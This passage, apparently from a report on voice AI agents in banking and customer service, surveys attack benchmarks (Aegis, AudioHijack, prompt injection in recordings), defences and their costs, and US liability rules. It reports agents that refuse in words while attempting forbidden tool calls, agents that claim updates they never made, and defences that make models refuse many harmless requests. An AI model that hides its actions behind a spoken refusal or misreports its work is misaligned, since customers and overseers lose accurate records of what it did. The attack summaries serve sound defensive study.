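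User preference is a poor guide to whether an agent completes tasks. VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown, the first real-world benchmark for voice AI* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio tied for first place in the initial preference ranking. But Google's live version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest completion rate of the three agents in *τ-Voice*.

#### The right tool with the wrong details

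*Audio2Tool* (Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues, 2026) scored the choice of tool separately from its arguments, using about 30,000 synthetic speech queries for cars, homes and wearable devices. The table shows results for Qwen3-Omni-30B, the largest model tested that takes in sound directly. An exact match requires every tool and argument to be correct.

| Type of request | Right tool | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
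| Direct command without details ("open the trunk") | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Command with details ("set the temperature to 72") | 84.6% | 15.6% |
| Correction in mid-sentence ("7... wait, make it 8") | 81.5% | 24.8% |
| Conversation over several turns | 54.6% | 16.3% |
| Second speaker also giving a command | 41.7% | 12.4% |

The drop in the second row probably has a cause other than mishearing, because the text model Qwen 8B, given the exact written words, chose the right tool for 77.1% of these commands but achieved an exact match for only 10.1%. The models may have chosen roughly the right action but written the arguments in a form that the benchmark did not accept. A bank's software would reject some malformed arguments, but a well-formed but wrong account number could go through.

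The two-speaker test resembles the call in which the customer's brother talks in the background. Its score measures how often the model chose the right tool, not how often it obeyed the wrong person. Pahwa and colleagues tested only open models and no customer-service tools, so their results show a type of error but not how often it occurs in a commercial call centre.

#### Several requests in one call

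*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial agents that were current in November 2026: GPT-Live-1, two of OpenAI's Realtime models, Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live. With one request, the agents chose the right tool and arguments on the first attempt in 97% to 100% of cases. With five or six requests, they got everything right in 64% to 89% of cases.

Much of that drop occurs because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of requests. An agent that handled each of five independent requests correctly 97.6% of the time would score about 89% (0.976⁵ ≈ 0.89), close to GPT-Live-1's 88.75% with several requests. Realtime 1.5's 63.75% corresponds to about 91% per request, well below its perfect score on single requests, so handling several at once seems to have made it less accurate on each one.

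When the user withdrew one of the five requests, GPT-Live-1 left the unwanted result out of its report only 40% of the time. This suggests that the agent can lose track of what the user still wants. It doesn't show that a cancelled bank transfer would go ahead, because the benchmark scored what the agent reported, not whether it cancelled the underlying operation.

Interruptions also affected what users learned. When a user interrupted a report with a question, Realtime 2 never returned to the rest of the report and left out 80% of the required items, compared with 7% for GPT-Live-1. A customer who interrupts a bank's agent might never hear that it has also changed her address, so she might not object.

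The audio was clean, the tools were simulated and nobody tried to deceive the agents. These are the errors that remained under favourable conditions.

### When the agent says one thing and does another

A spoken refusal does not prove that the agent took no action. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six text models simulated tools in finance, medicine, law and three other fields, and tried to get them to make forbidden tool calls. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules but also called tools to query patient data and export a document.

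The researchers counted a case as a "GAP" if the model's final reply refused the request and revealed no private data, but the model had attempted at least one forbidden tool call. They tested three system prompts. Even when the prompt told the models to check authorisation before every call, 219 of about 4,500 attempts (roughly 5%) were GAP cases.

A prompt that encouraged tool use made the problem worse for most models. GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times with this prompt, and in 211 of those cases (79%) it also attempted a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the proportion was 7%. An organisation that tells its agent to be helpful and always use its tools may therefore make forbidden calls more likely without the agent's replies revealing it.

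The figures need careful interpretation because the researchers scored only the final reply, which came after all the tool calls. A model might have looked up a private record and then refused to reveal it, which would be better than reading it aloud. But refusing after using a transfer tool is too late, because the tool call itself moves the money.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tried blocking forbidden calls with separate software. The models kept attempting these calls at about the same rate, although the test could have missed a change smaller than about 10 percentage points. Private data appeared less often in the replies of all six models. In the invented bank example, blocking lowered the chance of passing the authorisation stage but did not make the model more cautious earlier.

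These were typed conversations, so the rates may not carry over to speech. The risk could be greater in systems like GPT-Live, because the spoken refusal and the tool call would come from different models. In any such system, a reviewer who reads only the transcript could mark a harmful call as safe.

Agents also sometimes report actions they haven't taken. In one *τ-Voice* call, an agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without making any tool call. He, Zhao and colleagues found that Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live sometimes announced invented results before the tools had finished. A customer who believes such an announcement may not call back, and her parcel will then go to the old address because the agent never changed the record.

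### The Aegis tests

*Aegis* comes closest to testing the whole chain from manipulated call to wrong action with a deliberate attacker. The study built voice agents for a bank, an IT support desk and a logistics company, connected them to customer databases, and ran them on seven audio language models. The bank's agent could check balances, transfer money, freeze accounts and request higher credit limits.

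GPT-4o played the attacker and adapted what it said to the agent's replies. It adopted five personas, such as an impatient customer or someone pretending to work for the company. Each persona made ten attempts at each of five attacks, for a total of 250 conversations per model:

- Authentication bypass meant getting protected information or actions without logging in.
- Privacy leakage meant getting the agent to reveal personal or internal data.
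- Privilege escalation meant obtaining a limit or permission beyond what company policy allowed.
- Data poisoning meant getting the agent to accept and record false information.
- Resource abuse, as scored, meant getting the agent to help with something unrelated to its job.

The researchers ran every attack with both direct and query-only database access. Direct access let the agent read customers' records, while query-only access let it send requests through an intermediate layer and receive limited results. Each cell gives the success rate in percent, first with direct access and then with query-only access.

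| Model | Authentication bypass | Privacy leakage | Privilege escalation | Data poisoning | Resource abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4 → 0 | 16.8 → 0 | 9.5 → 4.4 | 4.8 → 8.4 | 62.6 → 58.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6 → 0 | 18.4 → 0 | 10.6 → 8.4 | 8.4 → 10.8 | 67.4 → 61.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2 → 0 | 21.2 → 0 | 14.4 → 10.2 | 11.2 → 12.4 | 57.8 → 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 → 0 | 13.6 → 0 | 8.4 → 6.0 | 6.2 → 9.2 | 43.4 → 53.4 |
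| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.2 → 0 | 15.2 → 0 | 6.4 → 3.2 | 3.6 → 7.2 | 36.8 → 48.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 18.0 → 0 | 27.8 → 0 | 27.8 → 14.8 | 18.8 → 15.2 | 71.8 → 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 16.4 → 0 | 20.8 → 0 | 24.4 → 12.4 | 17.6 → 13.2 | 54.4 → 44.8 |

#### What query-only access prevented

Query-only access eliminated authentication bypass and privacy leakage for all seven models. This is likely because an agent with access to a customer's record may also see the expected security answer, and a persuasive caller can get the agent to reveal it or accept something close. If the software holds the answer and makes the comparison, the agent can't reveal the answer.

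The simulated bank asked for a telephone number and a security answer, such as a city of birth. An impostor who knew both would still pass with either kind of access, because the software would receive correct answers. The attackers in the authentication test did not have these details.

In the other four tests, the attackers started with valid login details, which helps explain why restricting access to records did less to stop them. For example, an authenticated customer can ask for a forbidden credit limit without seeing anyone's records.

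#### What remained possible

The success rate of privilege escalation fell for every model but was still 3.2% to 14.8%. Some of these successes may be due to the simulated bank rather than the agent's judgement, because the bank's credit-limit tool, according to its documentation, may approve requests automatically in a special red-team mode. A real bank's software might have refused the same requests.

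Data poisoning became more common for five of the seven models, by between 1.2 and 3.6 percentage points. These differences are probably too small to mean much. Each model faced 50 attempts per attack, so a single conversation should change the rate by 2 points. Many reported rates are not multiples of 2%, so the actual sample sizes are unclear.

Resource abuse remained at 44.8% to 71.2%, and *Aegis* calls it the most challenging attack. But the test counted an agent as abused if it told a joke, named the capital of France or helped with homework. Such responses waste the company's money and may embarrass it, but don't change any customer's record. Combining these results with the others would make wrong actions look far more common than they were.

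#### How realistic were the attacks?

The bank agent's instructions were to follow policy strictly, but also never to refuse help or send customers elsewhere. A company worried about customer satisfaction might give a similar instruction, but it probably made the agents easier to manipulate, and *Aegis* does not report results without it.

The judge was also GPT-4o, and it worked from a transcript of the conversation. It could count an attack as successful because the agent claimed to have raised a limit, even if the limit had not changed. It could also miss a harmful tool call that the agent never mentioned. Comparing the database before and after each call, as in *τ-Voice*, would have measured wrong actions more directly.

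Three human attackers bypassed authentication more often than the synthetic ones. Against agents with direct access, the humans succeeded in 13.6% to 22.0% of attempts, compared with 9.2% to 18.0% for the synthetic attackers, and their rate was higher for all seven models. They had no consistent advantage on the other attacks. Because only three people took part, the result mainly suggests that automated tests may underestimate a skilled fraudster.

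Attackers' personas changed success rates by only a few points. Male and female voices also gave similar results. The researchers interpret the differences as possible bias, but these are mostly smaller than 2 points, and the samples are too small to support that interpretation.

The open Qwen models were usually the easiest to manipulate, although Qwen2.5-Omni had the lowest rate of resource abuse with query-only access. All seven models are old by late 2026, so these rates are weak evidence about GPT-Live-1 or Gemini 3.8 Live. The effect of query-only access is more likely to hold for newer models, because it depends on what the agent can see, not on how well the model resists persuasion.

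#### Newer benchmarks for account work

*VAmoS Bench* (2026) is a more current test of banking calls. In its 100 scenarios about bank cards, simulated callers speak to eleven current voice-agent systems over real audio connections. Each call has its own database, which the agent can use through five tools.

The benchmark grades the transcript, the tool calls and the returned records together, so a rule can require that the agent's statements match the database, or that nothing in the database changes before the caller has passed verification. The second rule would catch an agent that freezes a card before asking for identification, even if the conversation sounded correct and the caller turned out to be genuine.

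*VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) moves the setting to an energy company and makes the calls harder by combining several requests and varying the caller's manner. Researchers could repeat the *Aegis* attacks in either benchmark and score them by what happened to the records.

### Translation in multilingual support

Translation can also change a request before it reaches the tool. Suppose a German customer asks for a delivery at "halb drei", which means 2:30. A word-for-word translation gives "half three", which a British speaker would understand as 3:30. If the agent takes the time from the translation, it books the delivery an hour late.

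A readback helps only if the agent generates it from the arguments of the planned tool call. Then the customer hears the wrong time, "halb vier" (German for 3:30), and can object. If the agent repeats her original words instead, she hears the correct time and agrees to it, while the wrong one goes into the record. The recording and the German transcript will then both suggest that the agent acted correctly.

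An attacker could try to cause such a shift deliberately, as in Carmiel's imagined support call. The task-override attack on Qwen2-Audio comes closest to this, but it made the model transcribe speech instead of translating it. It did not change the meaning of a translation or lead to a tool call. *τ-Voice* and *Joi-Bench-Task* tested only English, so neither measures how often real requests go to the wrong place because of translation.

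### Attacks, pranks and plain errors

The record of a wrong action often does not show whether an error, a prank or an attack caused it. Suppose a restaurant's voice bot enters an order for 80 pizzas. The customer may have asked for eighteen, and the bot got the number wrong. A teenager may have ordered 80 for a neighbour as a prank, or a fraudster may have charged them to someone else's stored card. The order looks the same in all three cases, but each calls for a different remedy, and different people may bear the loss.

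The experiments have the same problem with labels. When an agent in *τ-Voice* changes the wrong order, it makes an error, because the simulated customer was honest. Getting the bot to tell jokes in *Aegis* is closer to a prank. Only some of the remaining *Aegis* cases, such as an unauthorised transfer or credit limit, would be misrouted actions caused by an attack.

None of these experiments attacked a voice bot serving real customers. *Aegis* used simulated companies, AudioHijack's tool misuse involved tools that the researchers supplied, and the backdoored speech models triggered transfers only in a simulated bank. The voice-cloning frauds in Kamel and colleagues' survey deceived human employees. Fraudsters may still have attacked deployed voice bots, since a company could record such an attack as ordinary payment fraud or a customer complaint without knowing that its bot was the target.

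## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A bank can try to stop a manipulated call by cleaning the sound, checking the caller, training the model to resist, or restricting what a tool call can do. Each of these also delays or turns away some genuine customers, so judging a defence takes two figures: the share of attacks it stops and the share of ordinary calls it disrupts. It also matters whether the defence still works against an informed attacker, meaning one who knows about it and designs the attack around it. The best AudioHijack detector, for example, missed far more altered recordings once Chen and colleagues simulated such an attacker. Few of the tests below include an informed attacker.

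### Cleaning the sound

The simplest filter adds random noise, which disturbs the tiny changes that make up a computed perturbation but leaves the much louder speech mostly intact. *SpeechGuard* (2024) proposed this for speech language models and reported reasonable robustness against barely perceptible jailbreaks. But in the tests reported in *SPIRIT* (2025), raising the noise level consistently made speech less intelligible and the model less useful, which is a serious drawback for an agent that already has trouble with names and email addresses.

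Re-encoding compresses and then decompresses the audio, which may remove the perturbation. This and other simple processing stopped Sadasivan and colleagues' wake-phrase sound when it was played across a room, but worked less well on the original file. The table shows how often the attack still worked.

| Processing | Original file | Recorded in a room |
|---|---|---|
| Sample rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
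| Full-strength noise reduction | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 1.5 to 12 kilobits a second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 24 kilobits a second | 50% | 0% |

An attacker who plays a file directly into a call bypasses room acoustics, so a bank that tested its filter only on sounds recorded in a room would overestimate the protection.

These sounds weren't designed to get past the filters, and Sadasivan and colleagues warned that an attacker who knew about the filters could adapt. Roh and colleagues later built an attack designed to survive compression. It succeeded 85.5% of the time on average after Opus compression at moderate bitrates, across three models and several tasks. In a test with music at 32 kilobits a second or less, the attack worked up to 60% of the time when it was prepared using simulated compression, but never when it was prepared without it.

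Roh and colleagues suggest randomly varying the processing or passing the audio through a codec of a different design, but they tested neither. Re-encoding is still worth having because it takes little effort and hinders attackers who don't have the model's weights or haven't prepared for it. It doesn't stop a plainly spoken lie, because codecs are designed to preserve speech.

Other filters look for ultrasonic commands. Wang and colleagues describe one that compares the sound's strength at several microphones and others that look for traces of the ultrasonic carrier. These checks should run on the customer's phone, because the bank receives a single compressed channel from which the phone has already removed most of the evidence.

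### Separating the voices and checking that they are live

The defence in *Piggybacking on Perception* looks for a second voice beneath the customer's. Software splits the incoming sound into a main track and a residual track. If the residual is loud enough, the software compares the voices on the two tracks, as a speaker verifier would, and then transcribes the residual. It blocks the request only if the voices seem to belong to different speakers and the transcript contains meaningful words.

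Across the ten kinds of overlapping command in the benchmark, this lowered the average success rate from 49.4% to 13.9%. High-frequency signals succeeded only 2.3% of the time, but commands on an ultrasonic carrier still succeeded 34.0% of the time and foreign-language commands 29.0%.

The rate of false alarms depended on the background noise. With recorded noise from a station, a street, a bus or a park, the system wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests. It blocked 14% with noise from a cafeteria and 35% with noise from a meeting room where several people were talking. A bank could use it for customers who call from the street, but it would often block a couple sharing a speakerphone.

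The method also relies on the attacker sounding different from the customer. The researchers acknowledge that it is less reliable against a replay or a good clone of the customer's voice, though they did not measure by how much. If an impostor is alone on the line, there is no second voice to detect.

Liveness detection checks whether the sound comes from a person speaking now, and synthetic-speech detection looks for signs that software produced it. Wang and colleagues also list two preventive methods: altering a person's recordings so that they are harder to clone, and marking synthetic speech at the source. A bank can't rely on the marks, because a fraudster can choose a tool that doesn't add them. Physical liveness checks may need special hardware or an enrolled user, which limits their use on ordinary calls.

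Kamel and colleagues found that informed attackers can get past existing detectors. A bank considering a detector therefore needs to know how often it misses voices made with recent cloning tools and how often it flags real callers, with both rates measured over the bank's own phone lines. Results on an older collection of fakes may predict both rates poorly.

Some genuine customers will also fail the check. A person who has lost their voice may call with a speech synthesiser, and the detector would correctly flag the speech as synthetic even though the caller is entitled to use the account. A fraudster speaking in their own voice would pass, because the speech is live.

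### Detecting malicious speech

*VoiceSHIELD-Small*, from the company Emvo, classifies an utterance as safe or malicious directly from the sound. It averages the output of Whisper's encoder over time and passes the result to a small classifier. Voice actors recorded the training and test clips in studios. The malicious clips included spoken prompt injections and claims such as that the speaker was the system administrator and needed a password reset.

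On 947 test clips, the detector missed 7 of the 300 malicious ones (2.33%) and wrongly flagged 1 of the 647 safe ones (0.15%). Another table in the same paper gives 6 misses (2.00%) at the default threshold. The false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it is based on one clip. That clip had a non-native accent and overlapping speakers, both of which are common on real calls. Four of the missed clips had heavy background noise. The developers tested only English and no telephone audio.

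Averaging over time may be a weakness against hidden instructions. The developers chose it to emphasise what persists through an utterance over brief events. A two-second instruction in a 30-second voicemail would contribute only about 7% of the average.

Feng and colleagues independently tested the detector by placing it in front of ten open models, and compared it with a system prompt instructing the models to be careful. The first five rows show how often attacks produced an unsafe answer.

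| Test | No defence | Detector | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request wrapped in a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request hidden among harmless content | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Up to 20 speaking styles | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Up to 20 signal changes | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The detector almost eliminated the most explicit attack but barely affected an attacker who kept changing the voice. The prompt was much better at stopping attacks, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests.

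The detector also caused far more wrong refusals than its developers' figures suggest. For a service with 10,000 harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.15% would mean about 15 wrong refusals, while the increase from 17.1% to 30.7% would mean 1,360 more than without the detector. Real customers would probably see fewer than that, because Feng and colleagues used harmless requests from a jailbreak benchmark, whereas the developers' safe clips were requests such as setting a timer. Neither set resembles a bank's calls, and neither study tried an attacker who computed a sound specifically to deceive the detector.

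A detector of this kind also has nothing to flag when an impostor politely asks for a routine transfer.

### How long can a check take?

A voice agent has little time for extra checks, because a cascade already replies more slowly than people usually do. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* reports classification times of 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics processor and 250 to 300 on an Apple M2 Pro. It gives 250 to 320 milliseconds for the conventional alternative, transcription followed by a text filter.

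If the bank's agent waits for 300 milliseconds of silence, runs a 300-millisecond check, and then takes 200 milliseconds to start a reply, the customer hears nothing for 800 milliseconds. She may think the agent didn't hear her and start repeating herself just as it begins to answer. During the check, a full-duplex model that updates every 80 milliseconds has to decide three or four times whether to speak, and anything new the customer says may need checking too.

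The bank could recover the time by having the agent reply after a shorter silence. But the agent would then interrupt during more pauses, including those a dishonest caller deliberately leaves mid-sentence. Shortening the wait to make room for a security check can therefore make an interaction-level attack easier.

Running the check while the model prepares its reply helps, because the delay then depends on the slower of the two:

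300 + max(200, 300) = 600 milliseconds

Delaying only the tool call while the conversation continues is better still. The agent can say "let me look at that", which takes about a second, while the bank's software holds the transfer and finishes a 300-millisecond check, so the customer notices no extra silence. This protects the account, but the agent can't take back a harmful sentence that the caller has already heard.

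### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it is still learning. In the notation used for perturbations, with θ for the model's weights and y for the correct reply, the developer tries to

minimise over θ: average over x of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log P(y | x + δ, c; θ) ]

The inner part finds the small change to each recording that does the most damage, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm. Finding the change takes many steps. With ten steps per recording, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) say that few researchers had tried adversarial training on speech-enabled language models because of the computation required and a shortage of training data. They trained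 a model on synthetic harmful speech, and Feng and colleagues report that it was safer than one with standard safety training.

The training covers only the kinds of attack it includes. Training against perturbations no larger than ε doesn't cover an angry voice or a fictional story. Wang and colleagues warn that such training can also miss unfamiliar acoustic conditions and make the model less useful. A bank that rents a closed model can't train it this way.

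Two other methods change the model's internal activity during a call without changing its weights. *SPIRIT* finds the internal units that react most to adversarial sound and replaces or silences their values. In its tests, the attack on an undefended Qwen2-Audio succeeded 79.5% of the time on average. The published abstract gives a best-case improvement in robustness of 99%, with negligible loss of usefulness.

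*SARSteer* (2025) instead pushes the model's internal state in a direction associated with refusals. It lowered the attack success rate on Kimi-Audio from 58% to 10% for harmful requests that another program had rephrased to sound acceptable. For requests with a computed ending, the rate fell from 14% to 6%, or from 7 successes in 50 to 3. The paper calls these attacks adaptive, but the researchers computed the endings as text and then had them read aloud. An attacker who optimised the sound against the steering might succeed more often.

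All three methods teach or push a model to refuse harmful requests. Someone attacking a bank may ask for an ordinary payment, so the methods are less relevant to banks than their success rates suggest.

### Keeping instructions apart from recordings

When a customer asks a bank's voice agent to summarise a voicemail, the bank's software can mark for the agent which audio is the customer's request and which is the recording. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested one way of separating trusted from untrusted input, which converts untrusted text to speech and leaves trusted instructions as text. This reduced the success rate of injected instructions from 27.3% to 1.3% on GPT-Audio mini, and from 50.5% to 15.8% on Qwen3.5 Omni plus.

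With the conversion to audio, the share of users' tasks that GPT-Audio mini completed under attack fell from 100% to 91.3%. For Qwen3.5 Omni plus, it rose from 82.1% to 93.4%, perhaps partly because the provider's interface had rejected 56 of the text samples. The conversion also adds delay and cost, and the paper does not recommend audio for deployment.

The result seems to conflict with the test by Hou and colleagues, in which GPT-4o-audio-preview ignored the typed question 97% of the time and answered the spoken one. The models and attacks differ, and *Render Before Reading* used fixed templates written for text, which may be less effective when a synthesiser reads them aloud. An informed attacker would write instructions designed to be spoken. The method also doesn't carry over directly to phone calls, because the customer's instructions are also audio.

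Wang and colleagues describe stricter separation for text agents. One system, CaMeL, works out the permitted steps from the user's request, so material it reads later cannot add any. For the voicemail, the plan might be "fetch, transcribe, summarise", and the agent could not act on a recorded instruction to send money because the plan has no transfer step. But a fixed plan may be too rigid for customers who change their minds, and it depends on identifying the user's request correctly, which is harder when her brother is speaking in the background.

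### Read-back

Having the agent read back the payee and the amount before acting adds perhaps five to ten seconds. It catches ordinary mishearing and can also expose a hidden command if the customer is listening. *Piggybacking on Perception* recommends a similar confirmation question when its voice separator has low confidence, but warns that the extra step hurts usability.

Read-back is much weaker against deliberate attacks, because the attacker may control the answer as well as the request. The chance of a wrong transfer is

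P(wrong request accepted) × P(wrong confirmation accepted, given the first error)

A second check adds little when the same cause can defeat both checks. As an invented example, suppose a sound in the customer's kitchen makes the agent mistake the payee in 60% of calls. The agent asks customers to confirm the payee, and they wrongly approve 25% of the mistakes. If the two steps were independent, 15% of calls would end in a wrong transfer (0.60 × 0.25). But if the sound is still playing when the customer answers, and it makes the agent hear "no" as "yes" so that 90% of the mistakes go through, the figure is 54% (0.60 × 0.90).

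When the caller is an impostor, the second probability is close to 1, because the impostor made the request and will say "yes" to it. A caller can also manipulate the conversation by talking over the read-back or claiming that it has already happened.

### Confirmation on a registered device

The bank can instead send the payee and the amount to a phone or app that the customer registered earlier, and release the payment only after she approves it there. The altered sound can affect how the agent interprets the call but not the text on her screen. An impostor with a clone of her voice doesn't have her phone, and a caller who says "that's done" can't change the record of whether she approved. In the kitchen example, if she still approves 25% of wrong payments through carelessness, the rate returns to 15%. The improvement comes entirely from the two channels being independent.

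The bank has to preserve that independence. As with a read-back, the message has to come from the planned tool call, and the bank's own software should write it, not the language model. The customer should approve on the device rather than read out a code, because a fraudster can phone her, pretend to be the bank, get the code and repeat it to the agent. Criminals also sometimes persuade a mobile operator to move a customer's number to their own SIM card, which lets them receive her text messages. The voice agent must not be able to add a new device on request, or an attacker will start by adding their own.

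This check may add half a minute, and it doesn't work for customers whose phone is lost or out of battery, some of whom are calling for that reason. None of the experiments described here measured its success rate with a voice agent, so the case for it rests on the separation of the channels.

### Limits outside the model

Software outside the model can restrict which tools the agent has, which records it can see and how much money it can move. An agent that only reports on parcels doesn't need a tool for changing addresses. Query-only access in *Aegis* was one such limit.

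A cap on amounts doesn't stop an attack, but it limits the loss:

expected loss = attempts × success rate × amount per success

In the invented bank without an authorisation check, 214 of 1,000 impostors succeeded. If each took $5,000, the bank would lose about $1.07 million. With a $200 limit on payments to new payees, it would lose $42,800. With the authorisation check as well, about four impostors would succeed and the bank would lose roughly $800. The limit has to apply to the account over a set period, because a limit per call would let an attacker take the same $5,000 in 25 calls. Genuine customers who need to send a new payee more than the limit have to use another route.

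Limits work against an informed attacker as long as they don't depend on anything the attacker can influence. If the model fills in the transfer tool's `caller_verified` field, a caller who convinces the model also passes the software check. The bank's software should take that value from its own verification record. Wang and colleagues found that existing controls on agents' actions rarely account for who spoke or whom the words were meant for. Even a carefully written policy can therefore approve the brother's request as if it were the customer's.

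### Handover to a person

The bank can pass doubtful calls to its staff. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* recommends human review when the detector's score is neither clearly high nor clearly low. The staff time needed depends mostly on the number of false alarms. In the earlier example, the voice check turned away 9,990 genuine customers and 990 impostors. Spending five minutes on each of those calls would take staff 915 hours.

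Handing a suspicious call to an employee helps if the employee can do something the agent can't, such as calling the customer back on her registered number. Otherwise, the employee may be no stronger a check than the agent, since cloned voices deceive people too, and an attacker may behave suspiciously on purpose to reach someone more sympathetic than the software. Handover can make matters worse if the agent's summary contains "identity confirmed" and the employee doesn't know that the caller only claimed this identity.

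### What each defence covers

The table maps the defences to the three levels of manipulation. "Informed attacker" refers only to the studies discussed here.

| Defence | Signal | Identity | Interaction | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and re-encoding | Computed perturbations | No | No | Defeated Opus compression |
| Voice separation | Overlapping commands | A second, different voice | No | Not tested |
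| Liveness and synthetic-speech detection | No | Replays and clones | No | Can bypass detectors |
| Malicious-speech detection | Little effect | Only if the words reveal it | Explicit pressure | Not tested |
| Training and internal steering | Attacks like those tested | No | Some persuasive wording | Only partly tested |
| Separating instructions from data | Commands in supplied recordings | Instructions from the wrong source | No | Not tested |
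| Spoken read-back | If the customer hears the error | No | Weak | Not tested |
| Registered device | If the customer reads the message | Yes, unless the device is compromised | Yes | Not tested |
| External limits | Limit the loss | Limit the loss | Limit the loss | Not tested |
| Handover | Depends on what staff can check | Depends on what staff can check | Depends on what staff can check | Not tested |

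### A more robust model, or less power for the model?

The argument for making models robust is that outside controls cover only what a rule can express. A payment limit won't stop an agent from insulting a customer, giving her a false balance, mishearing an amount within the limit or ignoring everything she says because of a muting attack. A better model helps with all of these and makes ordinary calls go more smoothly, while nearly every outside check adds friction.

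One reason to assume that the model will be fooled is that most of these defences made attacks succeed less often but rarely stopped them, and an attacker can call again. If a defended model is fooled by 6% of independent attempts, about 71% of attackers would succeed within 20 calls (1 − 0.94²⁰). Another reason is that robustness results apply only to the model tested, which the supplier may replace within months. A rule that payments to new payees need approval on a registered device applies whatever the model and however the caller words the request.

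The second argument seems stronger for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. An organisation can limit what its agent can do even if it rents a closed model that it can't inspect or retrain. With those limits in place, robustness matters most for what the agent says and for requests too minor to justify a second check, such as changing a delivery slot. Requests between these extremes are harder to handle. An address change moves no money, but a fraudster may use it to intercept a new bank card, so the limits have to account for what an action makes possible later as well as its immediate cost.

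## Who bears the loss when a manipulated agent acts?

Suppose a fraudster manipulates a bank's voice agent into sending $5,000 from a customer's account to a payee who withdraws it and disappears. The fraudster owes the money back, but if nobody finds them, the loss falls on some combination of the customer, the bank, the agent's suppliers and their insurers. The customer's share depends less on how the attack worked than on who legally counts as having given the order, whether the account belonged to a consumer or a business, and which payment network carried the money. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules with stolen cards and human clerks in mind. Some apply directly to voice agents, others only by analogy, and a few questions remain open.

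### An impostor calls about a consumer's account

In the United States, Regulation E, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), limits what a consumer can lose through an unauthorised electronic transfer. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* define a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it.

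A transfer made by an impostor using a clone of the customer's voice clearly meets this definition. The CFPB still treats the transfer as unauthorised if the impostor first tricked the customer into revealing her passphrase. Her carelessness doesn't raise her liability above the regulation's limits.

Those limits, set out in the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, depend on how quickly she reports the problem and whether the thief used an access device. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* lists telephone transfer codes as access devices, so a passphrase probably counts. It is less clear whether a voice does. The definition quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* includes any "other means of access" that a consumer can use to initiate transfers, which could describe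 a voiceprint. But the $50 and $500 limits depend on when the consumer learns of the device's "loss or theft", which may not cover cloning, because the customer still has her voice.

The table shows the most she could owe for one $5,000 transfer. In the passphrase cases, she learns of the theft on a Monday.

| What happened | Customer's maximum share |
|---|---|
| Cloned voice that does not count as an access device, reported within 60 days of the statement | $0 |
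| Stolen passphrase, transfer on Tuesday, reported on Wednesday | $50 |
| Stolen passphrase, transfer on Tuesday, reported on Friday | $50 |
| Stolen passphrase, transfer on Thursday, reported on Friday | $500 |
| Second transfer, more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an earlier one she never reported | $5,000 |

In the last two cases, the bank must also show that an earlier report would have prevented the transfer. The last case has no $500 cap, which matters because an attacker whose clone has worked once can call again. The customer owes nothing in any of these cases if the bank never gave her the required information about her liability and how to report a problem.

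She can report by telephone, and her notice counts once she has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if no particular employee receives it. If she tells the voice agent and it fails to record the report, she has probably still given notice. The bank can also have notice without hearing from her if it knows of circumstances that reasonably suggest an unauthorised transfer. An alert from the bank's own synthetic-speech detector might be enough, though this is an inference from the rule and not an established application of it.

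The rules are harsher if she shared her passphrase voluntarily. According to the CFPB's commentary, a consumer who lets someone use an access device to make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If a mother gave her passphrase to the adult son who may check her balance but not move her money, and the agent let him make a transfer, the bank might argue that the loss is hers. She could reply that she never authorized him to make transfers and that the bank's records showed this. Her position seems stronger, but the commentary doesn't address an agent that failed to apply a limit the bank knew about.

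### The exclusion for some telephone transfers

Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.3 Coverage*, Regulation E normally treats telephone transfers as electronic fund transfers. It excludes a transfer that begins with a telephone communication between a consumer and the bank, unless the transfer takes place under a telephone bill-payment plan or another written plan that contemplates periodic or recurring transfers.

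Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.3 Coverage*, a brochure describing the telephone service counts as a "written plan", and Regulation E then covers transfers through a voice-response system even if the customer rarely uses it. A bank that advertises its voice agent as a way to move money has therefore very probably brought those transfers under the regulation. But a hold-harmless agreement on a signature card is not a plan by itself, so a bank that launched the service without describing it in writing could try to rely on the exclusion.

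The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, excludes transfers initiated by a telephone conversation between a consumer and "an officer or employee" of the institution. A voice agent is neither, so the customer has a good argument that the exclusion does not apply. In *Kashanchi v. Texas Commerce Medical Bank* (1983), a federal appeals court applied the exclusion to a disputed telephone transfer of $4,900, but the caller had spoken to a bank employee. Whether the exclusion extends to software is an open question.

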